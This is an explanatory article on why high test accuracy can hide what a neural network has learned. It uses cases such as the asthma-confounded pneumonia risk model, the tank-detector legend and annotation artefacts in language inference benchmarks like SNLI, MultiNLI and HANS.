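# Why high test accuracy does not show what a neural network has learned: dataset artefacts, adversarial examples and discrimination

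## What a test score measures and what it leaves out

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech, translate text and read medical scans. Developers usually judge a network by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on examples collected in the same way as the training data but not used in training. Researchers have repeatedly found models with excellent test accuracy that relied on an accidental pattern in the data, changed their answer after a tiny change to the input, or made far more errors for one group of people than another. These failures are the usual reasons people want explanations of what such models do.

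### Training and testing

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the last produces a score for each possible label. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in some labelled examples, measures how far the scores are from the right labels, calculates which small change to each weight would shrink that gap, and makes those changes. It repeats this many thousands of times with other examples. The network can come to rely on any pattern that shrinks the gap, whether or not a person would count it as a reason for the label.

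A good score on the training examples shows very little about how a model will do on new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case of a model that stores every training image with its label. It scores perfectly on those images but can only guess the label of a new one. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training and use them to test the model.

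The true error of a finished model f is the probability that its prediction f(x) differs from the correct label y on a new example (x, y) drawn from P, the distribution that generates inputs and their labels. Developers want to know this error but cannot observe it directly, so they measure the fraction of test examples the model gets wrong. In lecture notes from Georgia Tech, Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) represent the result on each test example as a variable that equals 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. These variables are independent and their expected value is the true error, so measuring accuracy is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin by tossing it.

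Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far such an average can stray. Chan (2020) derives the two-sided form in a lecture on machine learning. For N test examples and any margin ε,

$$P(|\text{measured error} - \text{true error}| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and N to 10,000 gives a margin of √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. A network that scores 95 per cent on 10,000 examples therefore has a true accuracy between roughly 93.6 and 96.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This margin holds for any model and any distribution, and it is on the cautious side. The usual normal approximation gives about one percentage point in the worst case, and less than half a point for a model that is right 95 per cent of the time. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

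The guarantee has two conditions. The test examples must be independent draws from P, and the developers must have settled on the model without any contact with the test set. Researchers often break the second condition by testing many models on the same public benchmark. If each of 20 models has a 5 per cent chance of a misleading score, the inequality no longer limits the chance that at least one score is misleading, because the 20 chances add up to 100 per cent. The problem is worse when one model's score influences the design of the next. Dive into Deep Learning adds that the theoretical worst cases may be too pessimistic about practice. Collecting a new test set is a simple but costly remedy. However, the three failures above can all go undetected on a new test set of any size if it comes from the same P.

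### Three things outside the guarantee

Training and test data can share an artefact, a pattern that predicts the label in that dataset but is not what the task is about. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces an example from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose team was building a classifier for 54 classes of insect. The specimens were sorted into boxes by class, and student workers photographed them in alcohol, one box at a time. The alcohol formed different patterns of bubbles on different days, so each class had its own pattern. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the image regions that influenced its answers showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

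Hoeffding's inequality still holds in a case like this. The classifier's accuracy on photographs from those sessions was high, and a thousand more photographs from the same sessions would have confirmed it. But accuracy counts only whether f(x) equals y, so a rule that uses the bubbles (a shortcut) can score the same as a rule that uses the insects. Researchers call this underspecification.

The second gap concerns inputs that someone searches for deliberately. An average over P weights each input by how often P produces it, and P almost never produces a photograph with a carefully calculated disturbance in its pixels. A network could therefore score 95 per cent on the original test images and still fail on an altered copy of every one. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Because the person who makes one is not drawing at random, accuracy on random draws does not show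 how the network will handle it. Researchers concerned with such inputs instead measure robust accuracy, which is the share of test examples that the model still gets right under the worst alteration of a stated maximum size.

Averages also hide differences between groups. Suppose one group supplies 5 per cent of a test set, and a model errs on 40 per cent of that group and 2 per cent of everybody else. Its overall accuracy is 96.1 per cent. Computing the group's error rate separately exposes the problem, but the estimate is rougher because it uses fewer examples. In a test set of 10,000, the group has only 500 examples, and Hoeffding's margin for those is about six percentage points. If a group is missing from the test set, the test provides no estimate of its error rate.

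### The tank detector that learned the weather

Writers often illustrate shared artefacts with a story about tanks. In a common version, researchers trained a network for the US Army on photographs of woods with and without camouflaged tanks. The network classified the held-out photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all their photographs of tanks on cloudy days and all their photographs of empty woods on sunny days.

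This probably never happened. Branwen collected dozens of retellings and found that any citations lead only to other retellings. The earliest printed version in the collection is in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who introduce it as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus told it again in a book the same year without that word. The tanks stand in sunshine in the Dreyfus version and under cloud in many later ones. In other versions, the network detects the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Versions also differ on whether the task was to find tanks or to tell American tanks from Russian ones.

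The tank story may be based on a real event. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin had suggested at the talk that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. No record shows that anyone confirmed this. Branwen guesses that the talk was connected with work at the company Philco-Ford in the early 1960s, where Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs. If that is right, the story is nearly the opposite of what happened, because the project's image processing removed absolute brightness and the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

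Some research papers still present the story as fact. Buhrmester, Münch and Arens (2019) do so in *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, and *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) calls it "a real example". *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) calls it "probably apocryphal" and cites Branwen. Both surveys that present the story as fact pair it with a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. That classifier was real, but its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people could spot the fault.

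Branwen also argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger, because developers now routinely vary the brightness of training images, and because people would have plenty of true stories to tell if artefacts often ruined deployed systems. The point about brightness seems right. The second argument is weaker, since a shortcut that works on the test data does not lower the test score, and the known cases are mostly those somebody thought to look for.

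### Why a network is a black box

A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe without being able to tell how it produced them. Some models are black boxes because they are secret. For example, outsiders cannot inspect COMPAS, a commercial product that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, because a company owns it. A secret model may be very simple, in which case publishing it would show people how it works.

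Publishing a network does not make it understandable if the obstacle is its complexity. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone with access to a network can describe it completely and accurately by listing every weight and operation, but nobody could use that description. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million weights and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to label one picture, so a person checking one operation per second would need more than 300 years.

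Neural networks are hard to interpret because they are non-linear as well as large. In a linear model, which just adds up weighted inputs, each weight shows how much its input counts, however many inputs there are. A stack of purely linear layers would be no harder to interpret, because it is equivalent to a single linear layer. Neural networks have non-linear functions between the layers. These let the network compute things a linear model cannot, but they also make the effect of any one weight depend on how the rest of the network responds to that particular input. There may also be no single unit for "wheel" or "fur". A feature may correspond to a pattern of activity across many units, and one unit may take part in many such patterns, which researchers call superposition.

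Secrecy and complexity can also occur together, as when a company sells access to a large network and publishes nothing about its insides.

### Ways of explaining a model

Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after training. The most common kind of explanation is an attribution map, which marks the parts of the input that contributed to a prediction. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives the example of a model that rates the sentence "The movie was very good." at four stars, with an explanation that credits three of them to "good" and one to "very". One way to get such numbers is to hide parts of the input and see how the output changes. Another is to compute how sensitive the output is to each part. A third, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many variations of one input. Some researchers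 instead study the features inside the network, by searching for inputs that most strongly activate a given unit or for directions in a layer's activity that match a human concept. Others train an interpretable model from the start, such as a small decision tree, whose rules people can read directly. Some networks generate a sentence of explanation along with each answer, though a plausible sentence may misdescribe how the network reached the answer.

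### The studies behind the three complaints

In section 1.1 of the thesis, Camburu cites the three failures as reasons to doubt how accurate networks reach their decisions, and concludes that public trust and fairness require explanations that people can understand. According to the thesis, explanations can also justify a decision to the patient or client it affects, help doctors and judges see a system's limits, reveal patterns in data, and help with debugging. The failures alone do not establish that explanations are required, because a developer could also respond with a harder test, a separate score for each group or deliberate attacks on the network. Experiments would have to show whether explanations would have caught the faults.

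Camburu cites five papers on adversarial attacks. Szegedy and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014) and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) are about images. Jia and Liang's *Adversarial examples for evaluating reading comprehension systems* (2017) and Alzantot and colleagues' *Generating natural language adversarial examples* (2018) extend the attacks to text, and Carlini and Wagner's *Audio adversarial examples* (2018) extends them to speech.

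The evidence on discrimination comes from four papers. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender shades* (2018) covers commercial face analysis, and Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) examines COMPAS. Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?* (2016), found gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Webster and colleagues' *Mind the GAP* (2018) covers systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to and do better when the person is a man.

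Dataset artefacts have the longest list of papers, with six. Three concern language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another: Gururangan and colleagues' *Annotation artifacts in natural language inference data* (2018), Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg's *Breaking NLI systems with sentences that require simple lexical inferences* (2018), and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's *Right for the wrong reasons* (2019). Chen, Bolton and Manning's *A thorough examination of the CNN/Daily Mail reading comprehension task* (2016) is about questions on news articles. The other two are medical: Cooper and colleagues' *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005) compares models that predict which pneumonia patients will fare badly, and Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible models for healthcare* (2015) describes what such models had learned about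 asthma.

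## The pneumonia model that would have sent asthma patients home

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained computer models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which was more comfortable and cheaper. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, put the cost of a hospital case at about $7,500 in 1994 and that of a home case at no more than about $420. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients because a simpler model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. A hospital that followed this rule would send home asthma patients who needed urgent care.

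### How accurate the models were

The project had two sets of records. The first covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia, of whom 10.86 per cent died. Each record had 46 features, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues trained eight models on 9,847 of these records and tested them on the other 4,352 (*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, 1997). The second set, from a study called PORT, covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of them treated at home.

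The usual measure of such models is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the networks reached 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Logistic regression is a standard method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. On the hospital dataset, the networks scored only about 0.02 higher.

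The wide gap is less impressive than it looks. It comes from the PORT data, where the models predicted a "dire outcome", which could be death, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care. Only 34 of the 79 test patients with a dire outcome died. Logistic regression also did oddly badly in that comparison, scoring 0.774 after training on 1,601 patients when it had scored 0.829 after training on 800. The 2005 paper suggests that the method of selecting variables for the regression may have been at fault. A program that learned readable if-then rules scored 0.851, not significantly different from the network's 0.863. On the hospital data, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The project therefore gave up little accuracy by rejecting the network.

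### How asthma came to look protective

The rule learner searched the records for combinations of features that predicted the outcome. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner also found a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

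Rich Caruana, who worked on the networks, writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team then asked its doctors about the pattern. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted asthmatics at once, possibly straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help sooner. The 2015 paper presents the intensive care explanation as fact, but neither account gives figures for how hospitals treated these patients. The explanation matters because asthmatics sent home would keep the advantage of having sought help early but lose the benefit of intensive care.

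Some invented numbers show how intensive care alone could produce the rule. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Without intensive care 20 per cent of the asthmatics would die, but hospitals give it to all of them and only 5 per cent die. Of the other patients, 11 per cent die. The records will show 50 deaths among the 1,000 asthmatics and 990 among the 9,000 others, so a model trained on them will learn that asthma more than halves the risk.

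If e is the share of asthmatics who receive intensive care, their recorded death rate is

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = e \cdot P_{\text{treated}} + (1-e) \cdot P_{\text{untreated}}$$

where the two rates on the right are those of asthmatics who did and did not receive it. When e is 1, the untreated rate drops out of the equation. No number of such records could reveal the 20 per cent. This is confounding by treatment: the recorded outcomes reflect the care patients received as well as how ill they were.

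A held-out test set has the same defect. The table compares a model that learned the recorded risk with a hypothetical one that predicts the risk without intensive care. The test set contains another 10,000 patients with the same mix and the same care. The last row assumes that doctors send home everyone with a predicted risk below 10 per cent.

| Invented example | Model with the recorded risk | Model with the untreated risk |
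|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, asthmatics | 5% | 20% |
| Predicted risk, others | 11% | 11% |
| Predicted deaths among 1,000 asthmatics | 50 | 200 |
| Actual deaths among them in the test set | 50 | 50 |
| AUC on the test set | 0.529 | 0.471 |
| Deaths among them if doctors follow the model | 200 | 50 |

Both AUCs are close to 0.5 because each model uses only one feature, so most pairs of patients tie. But the dangerous model scores higher, and the safe one scores worse than guessing. A developer who chose by test score would pick the model that causes 150 extra deaths.

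### Why the team rejected the network

Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule, but nobody observed the rule inside it. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too." The inference is reasonable, because the network had asthma among its inputs and trained on the same patients, and the logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk. The team could have checked without understanding the network, by switching the asthma entry in patients' records from yes to no and comparing the predictions. Caruana's accounts mention no such check.

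The team rejected the neural network because they worried that it might have learned other rules like the asthma one that nobody knew about. They could have repaired the asthma rule itself by retraining the network without asthmatics, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling every asthmatic in the training data as a death, though the last would have confused needing care with dying. But doctors may have also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, and the network may have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with readable models such as logistic regression, in which a person could change the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

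Readable did not always mean short. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison contained between 90 and 427 rules each.

### A model that people can edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 hospital patients with a generalised additive model. This kind of model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Their version also includes terms for some pairs of features:

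$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts a probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline, f_j is the amount that feature j adds or subtracts, and f_ij is the extra amount that features i and j contribute together. A baseline risk of 10 per cent corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2, and a feature that adds 1 to the log-odds raises the risk to about 23 per cent.

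Logistic regression is the special case in which every f_j is a straight line and there are no pairs. The newer model builds its curves from many small decision trees, so it can represent a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs. People can view each curve as a graph and each pair as a heat map. The model had 56 terms, including 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.8576, compared with 0.8432 for logistic regression and 0.8460 for a random forest, a less readable method that combines many decision trees. Much of the gain seems to come from the curves, because the AUC fell by about 0.01 when the researchers replaced exact values such as age with the broad ranges that doctors drew up in the 1990s.

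The graph for asthma immediately showed the old pattern, in which having asthma lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete that term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without retraining the model. Neither edit recovers the true risk asthmatics would face at home. Deleting the term gives them the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients without asthma, and redrawing it requires a number from outside the data.

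Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before editing the terms. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern, which supports its fear of unknown rules, although the treatment explanation for these two is unconfirmed. The graphs also reflected other medical decisions. For example, predicted risk was lower for patients with no recorded result for a common kidney test, probably because doctors do not order it for people who look healthy.

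Reading the model helps only if somebody recognises that a term is wrong. Asthma stood out because the model treated it as lowering the risk of death. If intensive care in the invented example had cut the death rate among asthma patients from 20 per cent to 14 per cent, rather than to 5 per cent, the model would have shown asthma as a modest risk factor, since the death rate among other patients was 11 per cent. A doctor would probably have accepted that, even though it understated the danger of sending asthma patients home.

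Removing suspect features before training is a poor alternative, because the model could still learn part of the same pattern from other features, such as wheezing, and the pattern would then be harder to find. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to keep suspect features, see what the model learns from them, and then edit the model.

### Right for an insurer, wrong for a doctor

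Caruana pointed out in 2017 that the asthma prediction is correct for some purposes. An insurer that wants to know how many pneumonia patients will die, and how much money to set aside for the survivors, should predict fewer deaths among asthmatics as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. The prediction becomes dangerous when doctors use it to decide whether to give asthmatics that treatment, because the treatment is why fewer of them die.

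This makes the case different from the insect classifier that relied on bubbles. Testing that classifier on new photographs without bubbles would have exposed the shortcut, whereas the asthma pattern would hold in any hospital that gave asthmatics the same care. The fault is in using a prediction that depends on that care to decide who receives it.

In the 1997 paper, the researchers acknowledged a general problem with their plan, which assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The hospital dataset contained nobody treated at home, and sending patients home at random to test this assumption would have been unethical. The PORT data included patients treated at home, but doctors had chosen whom to treat there. In the 2005 analysis, the network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients. Hospitals had admitted 132 of those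 394, and the researchers had to assume that these patients would have done just as well at home.

### Predictions that assume current care

Later researchers have found the same weakness in models that doctors use now. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes the asthma case as a failure to distinguish risk "under current care" from risk under a different treatment. Its example of a model in use is QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, drugs that help prevent heart disease. QRISK3 predicts a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but its developers ignored that some people in the data started taking statins during those years. A person may therefore get a low score because similar people in the data took statins.

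Adding treatment to the model as another feature does not solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues tried it with a model from New Zealand that includes blood pressure medication. For one hypothetical woman, it predicts an 11 per cent risk of cardiovascular disease with the medication and 8 per cent without. This is not a reason for her to stop taking it, since the difference probably arises because doctors prescribe the medication to people who are already at higher risk. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend estimating the risk under each treatment option, which requires either randomised trials or data on everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

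In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. This is an experienced researcher's estimate, not a measurement.

Monitoring a model after deployment would catch some of these errors, but only after patients had been harmed. In the invented example, sending the asthmatics home would lower the dangerous model's AUC from 0.529 to 0.461, because patients it had ranked as safe would start dying. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proved that a harmful model can keep or even improve its AUC. In the paper's example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will die soon,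 although radiotherapy helps these patients most.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the patients have fast-growing tumours. Of these patients, 40 per cent survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 per cent survive six months either way. When the hospital withdraws radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients it predicted would die now die more often.

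A direct way to find out whether a model helps is to randomise access to it. In *From algorithms to action*, Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022) recommend trials that give the model to some groups of clinicians and not others, then compare how their patients fare. The 2005 paper reports that in a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, giving clinicians a model's predictions of death reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being.

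## Language inference models that learned the habits of annotators

The asthma pattern came from how hospitals treated patients, but the misleading patterns in natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, came from the people who wrote the examples. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral").

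One premise in a dataset called SNLI is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". It entails that there are at least three people on a loading dock, contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and leaves open whether the woman is selling the sticks to provide for her family.

SNLI contains about 570,000 such pairs, whose premises are photograph captions. The dataset's makers showed each caption to a paid online worker, who wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI, a later dataset with about 393,000 training pairs, used the same method on text from many genres.

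### Finding the label without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only the words and two-word sequences each one contained. Without the premise, a classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3 per cent of the time on SNLI and about 35 per cent on MultiNLI. Theirs scored 67.0 per cent on SNLI. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9 per cent on genres it had trained on and 52.3 per cent on new ones.

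To find the words that gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word w with each label c:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. With three equally common labels, the fraction is 1 for a word unrelated to the label and 3 for a word that occurs only under that label.

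"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" indicated contradiction, because negating a sentence is a quick way to contradict it. So did "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Entailed sentences contained general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", where the caption mentioned a dog, a guitar or a beach. For neutral sentences, workers added details that the caption neither confirmed nor ruled out, using words like "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Neutral sentences were also longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example of an entailed sentence, for a caption about two dogs running through a field, was "There are animals outdoors."

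The classifier did well by combining many weak clues, since no single word was enough to predict many of the labels. In MultiNLI, each of the words most typical of contradictions appeared in fewer than 8 per cent of the contradictions.

In this kind of experiment, called a partial-input test, researchers hide a part of the input that the task should require and check whether a model can still find the answer. A score well above what the model would get by always choosing the most common label shows that the rest of the input contains clues to the answer. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues found such clues in six of ten inference datasets, and other researchers have answered questions from image benchmarks without the images.

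The success of a hypothesis-only classifier does not prove that a model given both sentences relies on the same artefacts, because that model might compare the sentences properly. A low score does not prove that a dataset is free of artefacts either, because they can lie in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, which the classifier cannot see. In SNLI, for example, 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others.

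Gururangan and colleagues also tested full models. They divided each test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4 per cent on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. On MultiNLI the figures were 87.6 and 64.1 per cent. They concluded that the models relied heavily on the artefacts. The gap suggests this, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as doubtful labels. The models clearly used the premise as well, since a model that relied only on the same clues as the classifier would have got every hard example wrong.

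Deleting the easy examples would not repair the dataset. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain only in neutral and entailed sentences, and a model could learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

A benchmark can also require less understanding than its makers intended. The CNN/Daily Mail reading task has over a million questions. A program created them by blanking out one name in a bullet-point summary of a news article, and the system has to find the missing name in the article. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) used simple systems that scored 73.6 per cent on the CNN questions and 76.6 per cent on the Daily Mail ones, beating the best published results by 7 to 10 per cent. They believed these scores were close to the highest possible.

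### Changing one word

A more direct way to test a trained model is to write new examples on which a shortcut would fail. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from the SNLI training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word. In one pair, the premise describes a man holding a saxophone and the hypothesis describes a man holding an electric guitar. This counts as a contradiction because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event. In another pair, a very sad girl in the premise becomes a very unhappy girl in the hypothesis, so the premise entails the hypothesis. Earlier work by Jia and Liang, who added misleading sentences to reading passages, inspired this test.

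Glockner and colleagues estimated that people were more accurate on the new test (94.1 per cent) than on the ordinary SNLI test (87.7 per cent). Three networks trained on SNLI were less accurate on the new test, scoring between 51.9 and 65.6 per cent, compared with between 84.7 and 87.9 per cent on the ordinary one.

Accuracy may have dropped because the networks had not learned that the two words excluded each other, or because they labelled nearly identical sentences as entailments whatever the words meant. The second fault would cause many errors here, because 7,164 of the 8,193 new pairs were contradictions. It would also explain why two of the networks labelled more than 97 per cent of the synonym pairs correctly.

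There is good evidence that missing knowledge was at least part of the problem. One of the three networks, ESIM, was right on 40.2 per cent of contradictions whose word pair had never appeared in a contradiction during training, and on 98.5 per cent of those whose pair had appeared in at least 100 contradictions. So the networks could learn that two words exclude each other, but they needed many examples of that pair. A version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of relations between words, scored 83.5 per cent on the whole test.

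### HANS: a test built to make shortcuts fail

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed that a model would learn three shortcuts from MultiNLI, and built a test called HANS around them. The shortcuts are the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent rules, and all three label a pair as an entailment because of the words or phrases the two sentences share. Each of the last two rules is a special case of the one before it.

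The guess rested partly on a count of training examples in MultiNLI. The shortcut of assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise gives the right label for 2,158 examples and the wrong one for only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut.

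HANS has ten sentence templates for each of three shortcuts, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. The sentences are about doctors, lawyers, actors and similar people, any of whom could plausibly pay, visit or advise any other, so a model cannot work out the answer from how likely each event is. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label, "not entailed", so random guessing is right half the time.

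McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The best was BERT, which Google had first trained to fill in missing words in a huge amount of text. BERT scored 84 per cent on the ordinary MultiNLI test. The table shows its accuracy on HANS.

| Shortcut | What it assumes a premise entails | Wrong inference it produces | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
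| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 98% | 16% |

The other three models scored between 1 and 11 per cent on examples where the shortcuts fail. These scores are more informative than 50 per cent would have been. A model answering at random would get about half the examples right, so a model that gets nearly all of them wrong must be following some rule that gives the wrong answer. BERT got every example wrong when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

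People could usually judge the sentences correctly. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97 per cent accuracy. Online workers averaged 76 per cent, and they did about equally well whether the shortcuts gave the right answer or the wrong one.

Training on different data largely removed the fault. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100 per cent, and its MultiNLI score stayed about the same. BERT could therefore learn the right answers, but little in MultiNLI had required it to. Some of the improvement was shallow, though. In one experiment, the added examples included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then misclassified every example in which a passive premise did entail the hypothesis, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails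 anything.

### Equal test scores, different rules

HANS also showed that two models with the same test score can have learned different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. The copies all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small final layer that chooses the label.

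On the ordinary MultiNLI test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples. But on the HANS examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, it ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. All the copies did badly when the hypothesis wrongly reversed who did what in a passive premise, with none scoring above 4 per cent.

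Later work suggests that the better and worse copies are different kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that copies that use syntax and copies that rely on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. This means that the training error rises along any simple path that gradually changes the weights of one kind into those of the other.

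This is underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define as a property of the whole training procedure. A procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Let R(f) be the true error of model f, and let δ be a small tolerance. The set of near-equal models is then

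$$F^* = \{f : R(f) \le \min_g R(g) + \delta\}$$

Models in this set may behave differently on other inputs, but the developer cannot tell them apart by test score. Accidents such as the random starting weights therefore determine which one the developer gets.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with cases like the asthma rule, where a model must learn the misleading pattern to get the best score, so every well-trained model would have the same fault. Handling word order correctly does not lower a model's score on MultiNLI, but it raises the score too little for training to produce such models reliably.

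To see how common the problem is, they retrained models from several fields with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training:

- Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9 per cent on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.
- Ten networks that detect eye disease in diabetics differed more in AUC on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set.
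- Ten networks that classify skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For one type the variation was larger than chance would easily explain, though D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.
- Fifteen models that predict kidney injury, with five seeds for each of three network designs, had similar test scores but differed in how far they relied on when doctors ordered laboratory tests.

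They also repeated the HANS experiment with five separately pretrained versions of a larger BERT, each trained on MultiNLI 20 times. The correlation between a model's rank on MultiNLI and its rank on HANS was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. A developer therefore couldn't use MultiNLI scores to find the model that handles word order best. They would have to test each model on HANS, because a good result for one doesn't mean the next will also do well.

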